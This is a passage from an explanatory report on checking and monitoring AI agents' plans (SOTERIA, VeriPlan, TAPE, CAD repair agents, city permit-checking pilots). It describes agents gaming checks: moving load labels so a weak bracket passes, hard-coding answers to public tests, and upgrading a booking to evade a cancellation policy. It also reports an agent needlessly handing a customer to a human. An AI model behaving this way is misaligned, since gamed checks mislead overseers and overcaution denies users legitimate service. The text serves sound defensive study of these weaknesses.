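To measure the benefit, Bui and colleagues calculated the share of steps that the simulator accepted. This is a fair test because the simulator doesn't use the gate's output. The share was 71% for SAGE's plans and 60% for plans that a model wrote in one attempt. The comparison favours SAGE somewhat, because the tasks overlapped with the example plans in its memory. Adding only the gate to the one-attempt planner raised its share by 11 percentage points. Planners that already broke tasks into parts or reasoned step by step gained less, and their gains were not statistically significant.

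Reducing the number of impossible steps did not make robots do the right thing more often. On 305 tasks from another benchmark, with its own scoring, the gate removed redundant steps but left the share of correct results unchanged. The gate also takes some facts from the plan itself. In one set of tasks, 94% of the steps in SAGE's plans met their preconditions, yet 53% named an object that the robot could not see. Some of those objects may have been in cupboards, but the rules evidently don't test whether an object exists. If a plan tells the robot to find a teapot and pick it up, the gate can record the teapot as found even if the kitchen has none.

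### TAPE: dead ends and departures from the plan

An action can meet all its preconditions and still ruin the plan. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them. A check of the next move alone would allow the player to push a box into a corner, but if the corner isn't a target, the box is stuck and the player can no longer win.

Such mistakes add up. If an agent has a 5% chance of an irreversible mistake at each step, it has only a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps. Jeong, Kim and Lee (2026), in *TAPE*, distinguish between *planning errors*, where the agent chooses a bad action, and *sampling errors*, where it chooses a good action but writes a different one. Their system tries to reduce both:

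1. A language model writes several plans, and the system merges them into a graph of situations and actions.
2. A mathematical solver picks the best path through the graph that stays within limits such as a budget.
3. The system restricts the model's output so that it can write only the next action on that path.
4. If the result differs from the prediction, the system builds a new graph.

They tested it on Sokoban with GPT-4.1 mini. In ReAct, a common method, the agent plans one action at a time, while in Plan-and-Act it writes a whole plan first.

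| Method | Planning errors | Sampling errors | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 50.7% | 8.3% | 5% |
| Plan-and-Act | 47.7% | 4.7% | 17% |
| TAPE | 36.7% | 0% | 46% |

TAPE also beat the other two methods on household, question-answering and arithmetic tasks. Across all four benchmarks, including Sokoban, it raised success rates in the harder settings by an average of 21 percentage points. But its planning error rate on Sokoban remains high. If the agent had two independent suggestions at every step and always picked a good one whenever one existed, the rate would fall from 50.7% to about 26%. In practice, suggestions from the same model tend to share mistakes. The model also builds the graph and predicts each action's effect, so the solver can find an optimal path through an incorrect graph.

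When Jeong and colleagues let the language model choose the path instead of the solver, the success rate fell from 46% to 42%, which is within the margin of error. It fell to 36% when they no longer forced the model to write the planned action. For this model and puzzle, keeping the agent on its plan seems to have mattered at least as much as choosing the plan with a solver.

### VeriPlan: rules that users can adjust

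A plan can be possible at every step and still break a policy. Policies often concern order and timing, which model checkers handle well. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) lets people without technical training use a model checker. GPT-4 writes a plan and extracts rules from the user's request, and the user confirms the rules in plain English. GPT-4 also translates the plan and rules for the model checker. If the plan breaks a rule, GPT-4 tries again, making at most three attempts in total.

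The rule templates show how hard it can be to express timing. The template for a dinner party at 6 pm on Wednesday is

G (Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty

The brackets allow two readings. In one, the rule applies only if it is always 6 pm on Wednesday, so it never applies. In the other, the party must happen at that time *or later*. A party on Thursday satisfies both readings. A user who sees the rule translated back into English might not notice either problem.

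VeriPlan also has a slider for the strictness of each rule, which is useful for preferences but risky for safety rules. In the paper's main example, a counsellor must take three members of a family to another room, one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. After several failed plans, the user relaxes the rule about taking one person at a time, although it is a hospital safety protocol. The user did not need to relax it, because the task is the old puzzle of the fox, the goose and the grain, which can be solved in seven trips. The model checker had shown only that particular plans failed, not that the rules were impossible to satisfy.

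Twelve people tried the system, and it improved their ratings of quality, usability and satisfaction. The questionnaires measured their impressions, so they don't show how often the final plans obeyed the rules.

### SOTERIA: contracts, policies and branching plans

VeriPlan's plans are simple sequences, but many policies require different actions in different cases. An airline's agent may cancel a booking only if certain conditions hold, and it looks up the booking to find out whether they do. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks plans that branch in this way. Its agents call *tools*, which are programs that, for example, look up a reservation or change a file.

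Each tool has a *contract* with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. For example, a payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method as inputs and a confirmation number as output.

Policies are formulas about the sequence of tool calls. One airline rule is that an agent must confirm that the customer hasn't flown any of the flights before it cancels a reservation. In slightly simplified form, the formula is

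∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

This means that for every call c to the cancellation tool, there is a call c′ to the tool *No-Flown* that comes earlier (≺), concerns the same reservation and returns "true". Formulas can also require that a value comes from the right source, for instance that a refund is based on the amount in the reservation rather than a number the agent made up.

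A language model drafts the contracts and formulas from the policy document, and people check and correct them. This took a few hours for each of the three sets of tasks in the study.

The plan itself is a *guarded transition system*. It has states, which are stages of the procedure, and transitions between them, which usually call a tool. A *guard* is a condition that must hold before the plan can take a transition. The paper's example is a plan to cancel a reservation, which ignores all the airline's rules except the 24-hour limit:

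1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. If it is more than 24, refuse and stop.
4. Cancel the reservation and finish.

It reads like a sensible procedure, but it leaves out the check that no flight has been flown.

### The three checks on the cancellation plan

SOTERIA translates the plan into a form that Dafny, a program verifier, can check. For each state, the system works out what must be true when the plan reaches it. At step 4, for example, the lookup has returned a reservation and the booking is at most 24 hours old.

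| Check | What Dafny tests | Verdict on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Every tool call meets its precondition | Passes if cancelling requires only a valid reservation number |
| Progress | The plan can reach every state and never gets stuck | Passes |
| Policy | Every path obeys every rule | Fails, because no path calls *No-Flown* |

The progress check passes because "24 or less" and "more than 24" cover every possible number. If the planner had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", the plan would get stuck on a booking exactly 24 hours old, and Dafny would reject it.

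For the policy check, the system adds a log of tool calls to the model of the plan. Wherever the plan can end, Dafny checks that every cancellation in the log has a matching call to *No-Flown* before it. On the path through step 4, the log has a cancellation but no such call, so the plan fails the check before the agent has changed the reservation.

The planner receives the reason and can try again, up to eight times. The formula requires a call to *No-Flown* that returns "true", so the planner must add both the call and a guard that cancels only if the result is "true" and refuses otherwise.

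SOTERIA also lets planners combine smaller plans that have already passed, such as one for cancellations and one for refunds. With these sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without them. If no plan passes in time, SOTERIA uses the best partly verified plan and warns the agent which rules it has not been proved to follow.

### The runtime monitor

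A verified plan can't ensure compliance if the agent doesn't follow it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* distinguishes *verification*, which tests a plan against a specification, from *enforcement*, which determines what happens when a violation occurs or is about to. One form of enforcement is a *runtime monitor*, which checks each action just before the agent carries it out and can block it.

SOTERIA's monitor keeps a record of all completed tool calls. When the agent proposes another, the monitor checks the tool's precondition, provisionally adds the call to the record and checks the rules that apply. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a reservation before calling *No-Flown*, the monitor blocks the cancellation and returns an instruction to call *No-Flown* first. If that returns "true", the monitor allows the agent to cancel when it tries again.

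After each call, the monitor tests the postcondition in the tool's contract. If it doesn't hold, the system stops the task, because the verification assumed it would hold.

The agent normally receives the plan as a flow chart and may take actions outside it that break no rule. For example, it can look up a second reservation if the customer asks about it. A strict mode blocks every action outside the plan, including this harmless lookup.

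### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA on 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long jobs with files, documents and other software. They wrote 98 rules for these tasks. *Conformance* is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of the rules, and *success* is the share in which it also completed the task.

SOTERIA reached 100% conformance with all four language models on all three sets of tasks. No other method exceeded 93%. The table gives SOTERIA's success rate, followed in brackets by the best result for the same model with either no safeguards or with one of three existing safeguards.

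| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% (50.0%) | 35.1% (20.2%) | 11.6% (2.3%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% (36.0%) | 45.6% (38.6%) | 16.3% (2.3%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% (30.0%) | 56.1% (31.6%) | 9.3% (4.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% (56.0%) | 90.4% (46.5%) | 18.6% (11.6%) |

Part of the improvement comes from correcting agents that had been too cautious. In one retail task, Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards gathered everything it needed to exchange an item and then transferred the customer to a human. With a plan that named the next action, it made the exchange.

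On the airline tasks, SOTERIA cost about 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the same model without safeguards, because it made a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where it planned only once, it was cheaper.

### How much the verification contributed

The researchers also added SOTERIA's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Set-up | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
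|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without verification | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| Plus verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| Plus sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| Plus runtime monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verifying the plan before execution made little difference to conformance. With 50 tasks, the increase from 74% to 80% is three tasks and the increase from 54% to 56% is one, so both could be due to chance. The runtime monitor accounted for nearly all the improvement in conformance and most of the improvement in success.

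The proofs may still have been correct, because a proof covers only an agent that follows the plan, and these agents could depart from it. Some plans had also passed only part of the verification.

The table has no row for the monitor without verification, so it can't show how much the verified plans helped the agents recover after the monitor blocked an action. The closest comparison is with AgentSpec, an existing runtime monitor, and the researchers translated their rules for it. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, SOTERIA averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. SOTERIA had no violations in these runs, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

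### What 100% conformance means

The 100% figure needs the same caution as VerAct's zero violations, because it measures conformance only with the rules that the monitor enforces. It can't show whether a rule is missing or badly written.

The paper reports that the team corrected some mistakes in the rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. An agent could have followed all the original rules and still broken the airline's policy.

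Some of the formulas printed in the paper still look too weak, although the paper abbreviates them and the code may be stricter:

- **Compensation:** The policy allows $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount without testing which applies, so an agent could pay $100 for a delay.
- **Refunds:** The policy requires a payment method from the customer's profile or the original order. The formula also accepts any payment method if the agent has looked up the order, which another rule already requires. The payment rule therefore never blocks anything that the other rule would allow.
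- **Deleting data:** A database command that deletes rows must include the word "WHERE", which normally limits it to certain rows. The command `DELETE FROM orders WHERE 1=1` includes the word and deletes every order.

A sequence of permitted actions can also defeat the purpose of a policy. In one airline task, an agent without safeguards upgraded a booking to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the agent full credit. SOTERIA's monitor would have blocked this run because the agent never called *No-Flown*. But an agent could still follow the printed rules by upgrading the booking, looking it up again, confirming that no flight had been flown and then cancelling, because the formulas check the booking's class but not why it changed.

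The proofs also assume that the tool contracts are true. Suppose *No-Flown* returns "true" whenever its database has no record of a flight, even if the database is out of date. The tool would still satisfy a contract that requires only a true-or-false answer. Dafny would approve the plan, the monitor would allow the cancellation, and the customer might get a refund for a flight they had taken.

An agent that follows the rules may still fail to finish its task. With SOTERIA, agents completed between 9.3% and 18.6% of Toolathlon tasks. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of the 43 tasks but broke a rule in 8 of those. With SOTERIA, it completed 8 and broke no rules. Which result is better depends on the rules. Listing a folder before writing a file is a good habit, but skipping it often does no harm. A rule that prevents someone from deleting a company's data is worth enforcing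 even if it leaves a few tasks unfinished.

### Rules about the future

Most of the rules in the study concern past actions, such as "before writing a file, list the folder or read the file". A monitor can easily enforce such a rule by checking its record when the agent tries to write.

Another Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, to confirm the contents. The monitor can't enforce this rule by blocking actions, because no single action breaks it. The read can only happen after the write, so blocking a write until the file has been read back would stop agents from ever writing files. But if the monitor allows the write, the agent may finish without reading the file.

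Computer scientists call a rule that something bad must never happen a *safety property*, and a rule that something must eventually happen a *liveness property*. A breach of a safety property occurs at a definite moment, but a breach of a liveness property is certain only when the task ends, because the required action could still happen until then. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* worked out which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run. According to the summary of this work in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), a monitor that can only stop the program can enforce only safety properties. A monitor that can also insert actions can enforce some liveness properties. For example, if a policy requires a file to be read back, the monitor can read it back itself.

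Checking the whole plan is simpler because the check can examine every ending in advance. Suppose a plan has the agent write a report, then read it back if there is enough time and stop otherwise. The path that stops without reading the report back breaks the rule, so SOTERIA rejects the plan before the agent writes anything. The check includes paths on which the agent gives up, and it accepts only plans without loops, so that every path has an end.

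The agent may still skip the reading when it carries out the plan. SOTERIA's monitor therefore checks for unfinished obligations at the end of the task. This works well for files, because the agent can usually still read one it skipped.

On a building site, the end of the task can be too late to discover a missed inspection. OSHA requires employers to inspect the props immediately before, during and immediately after a concrete pour. A monitor can block the fourth-floor pour if nobody has inspected the props, but it can't block the pour over a missed inspection afterwards, because the wet concrete is already resting on the props by then. A check of the whole schedule on Monday can at least reject it if nobody is assigned to inspect the props after Thursday's pour.

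## Deciding what to do when a plan fails a check

When a plan fails a check, the team can repair it, reject it, waive the rule or refer the case to a person.

| Response | When it is right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and recheck | The fault is clear and the planner can fix it | The 5 mm bracket is too weak, so the designer makes it thicker |
| Reject | No permitted change would fix the fault, or the planner has used up its attempts | A schedule works only if concrete reaches full strength in a day |
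| Waive the rule | The plan breaks the rule but still serves its purpose, and someone with authority over the rule agrees | A city doesn't require a survey of a steep slope because all the work is inside a basement |
| Refer to a person | Data is missing or the rule requires judgement, as with ARCHER's MANUAL_CHECK | A kitchen must have "enough ventilation" |

With a waiver, an engineer might accept a safety factor of 1.4 where the rule requires 1.5. But a waiver can't make a safety factor of 0.9 acceptable, because the part will still bend permanently.

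### What a failure report should contain

A designer can do little with a report that says only "strength check failed". For the 5 mm bracket, a useful report would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan version | Bracket, revision 3 |
| Rule | Safety factor of at least 1.5 |
| Location | Where the bar meets the wall |
| Conditions | 200 N at the tip, 6061-T6 aluminium |
| Measured stress | 240 MPa |
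| Highest permitted stress | 184 MPa |

The designer can use the last two values to work out how much to change. Stress falls with the square of the thickness, so the bar must be at least 5 × √(240/184) = 5.71 mm thick. The location also matters, because if the high stress is at the edge of a screw hole, the designer might need to move the hole instead of thickening the bar.

The report should also distinguish a plan that broke a limit from a check that didn't finish, because making a bracket thicker may not help if the software couldn't mesh it.

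### Repairing designs with simulation results

Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, tested how well AI agents use such reports. They collected 50 engineering briefs from sources such as patents, supplier datasheets and student competitions. One brief is for the tubular frame of a single-seat off-road vehicle. Its requirements include a stress of at most 246.7 MPa in the tubes, movement of at most 25 mm at the driver's helmet, and no buckling below 1.5 times the rollover load.

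The process has four steps:

1. The agent writes a CAD program and labels the surfaces that carry loads or supports.
2. A separate program runs FEA on the design and compares the results with the requirements.
3. The agent receives a short report that lists failed requirements, measured margins, problems with the labelled surfaces and any analysis that failed. It doesn't see the evaluation files or the raw logs.
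4. The agent revises the design and submits it again, for up to ten attempts.

In the main experiment, which used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, none of 400 first attempts met every requirement. After one round of feedback, one of 400 revised designs did. More rounds helped GPT-5.5, which met 38.8% of the requirements on average with two attempts and about 10 minutes per design, and 60.5% in the longest run, which took 68 minutes per design. In that run, 9 of the 50 designs met every requirement.

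The other 41 designs still failed at least one requirement. A frame that buckles when the vehicle rolls over is no use, even if it meets most of its requirements. Newer models would probably do better, but a team using this method needs a rule for when to stop.

Son and colleagues describe three successful repairs. The agent added bracing to a column that was too weak. It removed fragile details from a launcher and sent the load through a simpler, stiffer body. It also corrected errors in the density and mass of a spacecraft panel while leaving the outside much the same. The column repair is the most reassuring, because the other two are sound only if nobody needed the removed details and the workshop uses the material with the corrected density.

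### Training a model on the checker's verdicts

*PhyCAD* instead uses the checker during training. Its language models are trained on design tasks and learn from the results, then write each new design in one attempt without running a simulation.

The checker has three stages, and a design's level is the number of stages it passes:

| Level | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | The program doesn't produce a valid solid |
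| 1 | The solid is valid, but its size or features are wrong |
| 2 | The geometry is right, but the analysis fails or the part exceeds a limit on stress, movement or mass |
| 3 | The design meets every requirement |

Adding up separate scores for mass, stress and size would let a very light bracket make up for being too weak. To prevent this, the model writes several designs for each task, and design i receives the score

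Aᵢ = λ₁(Lᵢ − L̄) + λ₂rᵢ

Lᵢ is the design's level, L̄ is the average level of the group, and rᵢ is a ranking from −1 to 1 among designs at the same level. Training makes designs with high scores more likely. Two rankings can differ by at most 2, so if λ₁ is more than twice λ₂, a design at a higher level always scores higher than one at a lower level.

In a test of 3,373 tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B met all the requirements in 0.74% of tasks before training, 36.64% after learning from example designs, and 55.71% after training with the checker. Claude Opus 5 reached 7.29% and GPT-5.6 Sol 15.51% on the same tasks, but neither had been trained specifically for this kind of task.

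The scores and the training use the same kinds of measurement, so the scores can't show what those measurements miss, such as the peak stress in the 1% of a part's volume that the checker excludes.

Training also rewards low mass and stops rewarding spare strength beyond a 10% margin, which favours designs close to the limit. A second analysis could well reject a design with a 10% margin, because the two methods Luo and colleagues compared typically gave stress values that differed by more than 10% at the default resolution.

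### How repeated repair produces false passes

A repair loop stops when the checker accepts the plan, whether or not the plan is feasible. Suppose each revision has a 10% chance of fixing the fault and a 2% chance of hiding it from the checker. After one revision, 2% of the plans have passed with the fault still in them. After ten revisions, the checker has accepted 72% of the plans, and 12% of all plans have passed with the fault still in them.

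Repeated revision is riskier when the task is impossible, because any plan that passes the check must be infeasible. If the checker has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each revision, it will accept an infeasible plan within ten revisions 18% of the time, and within fifty 64% of the time. These figures assume that the chance stays constant. An agent that learns from each report which changes satisfy the checker could get an infeasible plan accepted sooner.

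The bracket shows how a repair can hide a fault. Suppose the agent, like those in the study by Son and colleagues, labels the surface that carries the load. If it moves the label from the tip to a point 76 mm from the wall, the calculated stress falls from 240 to 182 MPa, and the 5 mm bracket passes although it is no stronger. This could happen without any intent to cheat, because the agent might try several changes and keep the one that passes.

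Son and colleagues address the objection that their agents repeatedly see the requirements and the failed margins. They reply that engineers also know the requirements from the start and keep working until a design meets them. That is a good reason to show the agent the requirements, and hiding the stress limit would only make it guess. But a human engineer who passed the check by moving the load would usually know that the bracket was no stronger, and an agent might not. The team should therefore prevent the agent from editing the approved loads, supports and materials.

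### Hidden tests

Another defence is to hide some tests from the agent. Ding, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?*, did this with agents that designed circuits for tasks such as matching stereo images. Each agent received a specification, a correct but slow C++ program, and one public test. The hidden tests covered a wider range of inputs, including unusual cases that the researchers derived from the specification. The researchers added tests until they ran every branch of the C++ program.

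An agent given only the public test could pass it by storing the expected answer. This would fail on the hidden tests because the agent doesn't have their inputs.

The agents had up to five rounds of an hour each. A valid design had to pass the hidden tests, fit within limits on the chip's resources and allow the software to route its wires. Agents that wrote the circuit code directly failed to produce a valid design in 3 of 18 runs, while all 18 runs succeeded when agents wrote C++ that another program converted into a circuit. The paper doesn't report how many designs passed the public test but failed the hidden ones, which would be the best measure of how useful the hidden tests were.

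Hidden tests become less useful as the agent learns from them. In this study, each new round began with results from up to three earlier rounds. Telling the agent only whether it passed reveals little about the tests over five rounds, but listing the failed inputs would let it write a special case for each. A team could therefore give detailed reports on the open tests and run a final hidden set once. If the plan fails and the agent repairs it, the team needs new hidden tests before approving it.

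The hidden tests also have to be able to catch faults that the open ones miss. Hidden tests of the robot gripper's listed requirements, for example, would not have revealed its loose gear. For the bracket, a second team could choose the load's position independently or repeat the calculation with other software.

### Rechecking the whole plan

Fixing one problem in a design can make it fail a check it passed before. If a bracket 5 mm thick is too weak but weighs 27 grams, it meets a 30-gram weight limit. Thickening it to 6 mm makes it strong enough but raises its weight to 32.4 grams. A team that repeated only the strength check would approve the overweight bracket.

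Claude Opus 5's results in *PhyCAD* suggest that such conflicts are common. Its designs met the stress limit in 50% of tasks and the movement limit in 47%, but met both of these and the mass limit in only 8%. A heavier part is usually stronger and stiffer, so adding material to meet the first two limits makes the mass limit harder to meet.

The safest approach is to run every check on the final version. While a designer is still working, the quickest relevant checks are enough, but a pass from an earlier version shouldn't count towards approval unless someone can show that later changes didn't affect the result.

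Sometimes a plan can't be repaired. If the bracket must be 20 mm wide, a safety factor of 1.5 requires a thickness of at least 5.71 mm, but the 30-gram limit allows at most 5.56 mm. No solid bar of that width can meet both limits, however many times the agent tries. The right response is to reject the plan and report the conflict to whoever set the limits. That person could allow a narrower, thicker bar, such as one 15 mm wide and 6.6 mm thick, which would weigh about 27 grams and just reach the required strength.

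### Waivers in chip design and building codes

Chip makers and building departments both allow exceptions, but different people decide on them.

| Exception | Who usually decides | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver of a chip design rule | The foundry | Measurements from test chips, or a simulation of the shapes in question |
| Modification of a building-code rule | The building official | Reasons why the rule is impractical in this case, and why safety won't suffer |
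| Alternative compliance | The building official | Tests or calculations showing that another method works at least as well |
| Zoning variance | A local board or hearing officer | Hardship caused by the site, such as an awkwardly shaped plot |

The foundry decides whether to waive a chip design rule because it knows what its factory can make. A common case is memory cells, which foundries often pack more tightly than the ordinary rules allow, after testing that exact pattern. Under alternative compliance, unlike a waiver, the design must still achieve the rule's purpose. A zoning variance typically concerns things like a building's height or its distance from the street, and does not permit unsafe construction.

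The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes a test of CivCheck, a commercial checking tool, on 29 old permit applications. The tool flagged four for lacking a survey of the ground, but city staff had used their discretion not to require one. One of the sites had steep slopes, which normally make a survey necessary, but all the work was inside an existing basement. The intake staff asked the city's geotechnical team, which confirmed that the work was unrelated to the slopes.

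That case has the main elements of a good waiver: a specific rule, a reason why its purpose doesn't apply, and advice from someone who understands the risk. The team should record these in writing, along with who made the decision and which version of the plan it covers. Neither the agent that wrote the plan nor anyone whose only interest is the deadline should be able to grant the waiver. Before granting one, the team should check whether the plan can be repaired. The VeriPlan user who relaxed a hospital safety rule could have kept it, because a valid plan existed.

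Waivers weaken a check as they accumulate, and a broad waiver can hide later mistakes. Suppose a foundry accepts a 0.139 µm gap between two pieces of metal where the rule requires 0.140 µm. If the waiver turns off the spacing rule for the whole block, the checker will also ignore a 0.050 µm gap that someone creates there next week. The checker would still catch that gap if the waiver named the two original shapes and the accepted distance.

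Small risks from waivers also add up. If a chip has 200 waivers and each has an independent 0.1% chance of ruining it, the combined risk is about 18%. Waivers can depend on each other too. An official might accept a long escape route because a building has sprinklers, while a colleague accepts the removal of sprinklers from one floor because the escape routes are short. Each decision looks reasonable alone, so someone should review all the waivers together before sign-off.

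If staff keep granting the same waiver, the rule probably needs to change. Seattle could add an exemption for work that stays inside an existing building. A tester could then try the exemption on difficult cases, such as a plan to deepen a basement.

### City permit pilots

Several American cities are testing tools that check permit applications and leave the decision to a person. Stateline's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026) reports that Denver approved a five-year contract worth about $4.6 million. The city wants to raise the share of applications it accepts in the first round from 37% to 80%. Louisville is testing a system with a small group of builders. Kitsap Daily News' *New AI tool to streamline residential building permits in PO* (2026) reports that Port Orchard, Washington, approved a free one-year pilot for single-family homes.

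Honolulu has used CivCheck for longer and has the most encouraging figures. According to Stateline, the average number of review cycles for one- and two-family home applications fell from 3.4 to 1.4. Applicants who used the tool needed an average of 7.7 corrections per application, compared with 23.5 for those who didn't. The city and the vendor supplied the figures. Applicants who used the tool may have been better prepared or had simpler projects, so the difference may not all be due to CivCheck.

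*Complete Permit Applications the First Time* (2026), a case study of Bellevue, Washington, by the vendor Govstream.ai, reports that 67% of applications were complete on first submission, up from 22%, and that the tool correctly identified 96% of the required documents. These figures come from replaying 276 permits from 2025, which can test whether the software finds missing documents but not whether applicants would have supplied them. MBAKS's *Bellevue reports early success with AI-assisted permitting* (2026) says that human reviewers will continue to make the permit decisions.

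Everett, also in Washington, uses the same vendor. The City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026) is worth up to $460,000 and requires a test before wider use, with about 100 scenarios in three groups:

- About 30 complete and compliant applications, which should pass without flags.
- About 30 that lack critical information, which the system should identify.
- About 30 that are non-compliant or incomplete, which the system should flag and direct towards a solution.

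The first group measures false alarms and the other two measure false passes, so a tool that passes or flags everything would do badly. But the vendor runs the test, and the clause calls for a written scorecard but sets no minimum score. The groups are also small, so even a system that caught all 30 non-compliant applications could still miss up to about 10% of such cases in general. The contract's separate targets include halving resubmissions and having at least 65% of applicants who follow the tool's guidance submit a complete application the first time.

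By mid-November 2026, Everett was expanding the pilot, according to Seattle DJC's *Everett expands AI tech test to speed housing permits*.

### Who measured 87% and 92%

The best-documented figures come from Seattle's test of CivCheck. The City of Seattle's *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026) reports that the tool's accuracy was 87% for completeness and 92% for compliance with design rules. City staff and CivCheck employees produced these figures together.

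CivCheck's 87% comes from the 29 old applications, which city reviewers had sent back for 90 recorded reasons. Its 34 completeness checks covered 55 of those reasons and found 48 (87%). The other 35 were outside its checks, so it found 53% of all the reasons the reviewers had recorded.

The 92% comes from 57 applications that were still under review. CivCheck made 1,262 checks of zoning, fire safety, stairs and similar matters, and the city compared them with the reviewers' final decisions:

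| Result | Share of checks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| CivCheck and the reviewer agreed | 91.7% | 1,157 |
| CivCheck passed something that needed correction | 6.4% | 81 |
| CivCheck flagged something that the reviewer approved | 1.9% | 24 |

That is an average of 1.4 wrong passes per application, despite the 92% accuracy. The share of faults that CivCheck missed is unknown because the report doesn't give the total number of faults. It missed about 32% of them if a fifth of the checks involved a real fault, and about 64% if a tenth did. In the second case, a program that passed everything would have been 90% accurate.

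The test has other weaknesses. CivCheck adjusted its checks during the pilot to match the reviewers' interpretations, so the result doesn't measure how well the tool handles new cases. The reviewers' decisions also served as the correct answers, so a fault that both the reviewer and the tool missed counts as agreement. In a separate count, reviewers commented on 86 of the 1,262 checks, and the city took their silence on the other 1,176 as agreement, though busy reviewers may not have looked at them.

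Stateline reports that CivCheck cut intake review time by about half. The city's report gives a similar reduction, from 54.5 to 29 days, but as an estimate of what would have happened if applicants had fixed every fault the tool found. The estimated saving for the full design review was only 15 of 161 days, because one slow reviewer can hold up the whole application. The city recommended a larger, voluntary pilot limited to checking completeness, which seems sensible given the evidence.

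### What a wrong pass would cost

In Seattle's design, applicants use the tool before they submit, and the city then reviews the application as usual. If the tool misses a fault and the reviewer finds it, the applicant loses about a month to another review cycle. A false alarm can lead an applicant to pay for an unnecessary survey.

The consequences would be much worse if a pass replaced the review. The 67 design checks cover smoke alarms, fire separation, escape windows in bedrooms and barriers that stop people falling. In the report's sample of common mistakes, smoke alarms and carbon monoxide alarms were each wrong in 44% of the applications that reviewers examined for such rules. An inspector might still notice a missing alarm before anyone moves in, but a bedroom window too small to climb through is harder to fix after construction and could lead to a death in a fire.

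A city could set different rules for different faults. A missing north arrow on a drawing might need no human check, but a person should confirm the result whenever an escape route passes a check.

### Legal responsibility and over-reliance

Cyrus Symoom, co-chief executive of the company that owns CivCheck, told Stateline that the tool only checks facts and that planners are responsible for vetting its results. But a planner's approval doesn't usually shift legal responsibility from the applicant to the city. Under the model building code that most American states and cities use, a permit doesn't authorise a violation of the code. In 1988, in a case home buyers brought against Stevens County, Washington's Supreme Court held that the duty to comply rests with permit applicants, builders and developers. An architect or engineer who seals the drawings also takes professional responsibility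 for them. A pass from an AI tool therefore gives the owner little protection if the building turns out to be unsafe.

Legal responsibility doesn't ensure that the responsible person looks carefully. Seattle's staff worried that applicants would treat a checklist as a substitute for the code, and that reviewers would look only at the items on it. Evidence from medicine suggests that the second worry is justified. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms using suggestions supposedly from an AI system. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Building plans are very different from mammograms, so the exact figures may not apply to plan review.

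Over-reliance can cancel out the benefit of a good tool. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 90 of 100 faults. A tool finds 80 of them, but the reviewer now trusts its report and finds only 40% of the remaining 20. Together they miss 12 faults, two more than the reviewer missed alone. In general, if the tool finds a share c of the faults, and the reviewer finds a share r alone but only r′ of what the tool missed, the tool helps only when

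(1 − c)(1 − r′) < 1 − r

A report that shows no failures should also list what the tool didn't check. An applicant in Seattle who sees "67 checks passed" could easily overlook the thousands of requirements in the city's codes that the tool never examined.

For the highest-risk rules, reviewers can record their own verdict before they see the tool's. Seattle's reviewers did their normal review first during the pilot, but this saves them no time. It takes less time to add a few applications with known faults that the tool has wrongly passed to the queue, and count how many the reviewers catch. The city can estimate r′ from this count and withdraw the planted applications before anyone issues a permit.

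## Keeping an approval valid while the plan is carried out

A permit or sign-off applies to one version of a plan and depends on assumptions about the site and whoever does the work. It can stop being valid after it is given if someone changes the plan, if conditions differ from what the checker assumed, or if the crew, robot or software agent does something the plan doesn't call for.

### One rod or two

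On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City fell onto a crowded dance and killed 114 people. Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues (1982) examined the wreckage for the US National Bureau of Standards in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse*. The walkways had hung one above the other, at the second and fourth floors, from steel rods attached to the roof framing. The rods passed through hollow steel beams under each walkway, and the beams rested on nuts and washers fastened to the rods.

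In the approved drawings, each rod ran unbroken from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. Each nut carried its share of one walkway, a load P. The steel fabricator replaced each rod with two. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam. The other hung from that beam, four inches further in, and held up the second-floor walkway. According to Texas A&M University's *The Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (2017), the fabricator wanted to avoid cutting a screw thread along the entire rod.

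Two climbers hanging from a rope illustrate the effect. If both grip the rope, each holds only their own weight. If the lower climber holds the upper one's ankles instead, the load on the rope is the same, but the upper climber's hands hold the weight of both.

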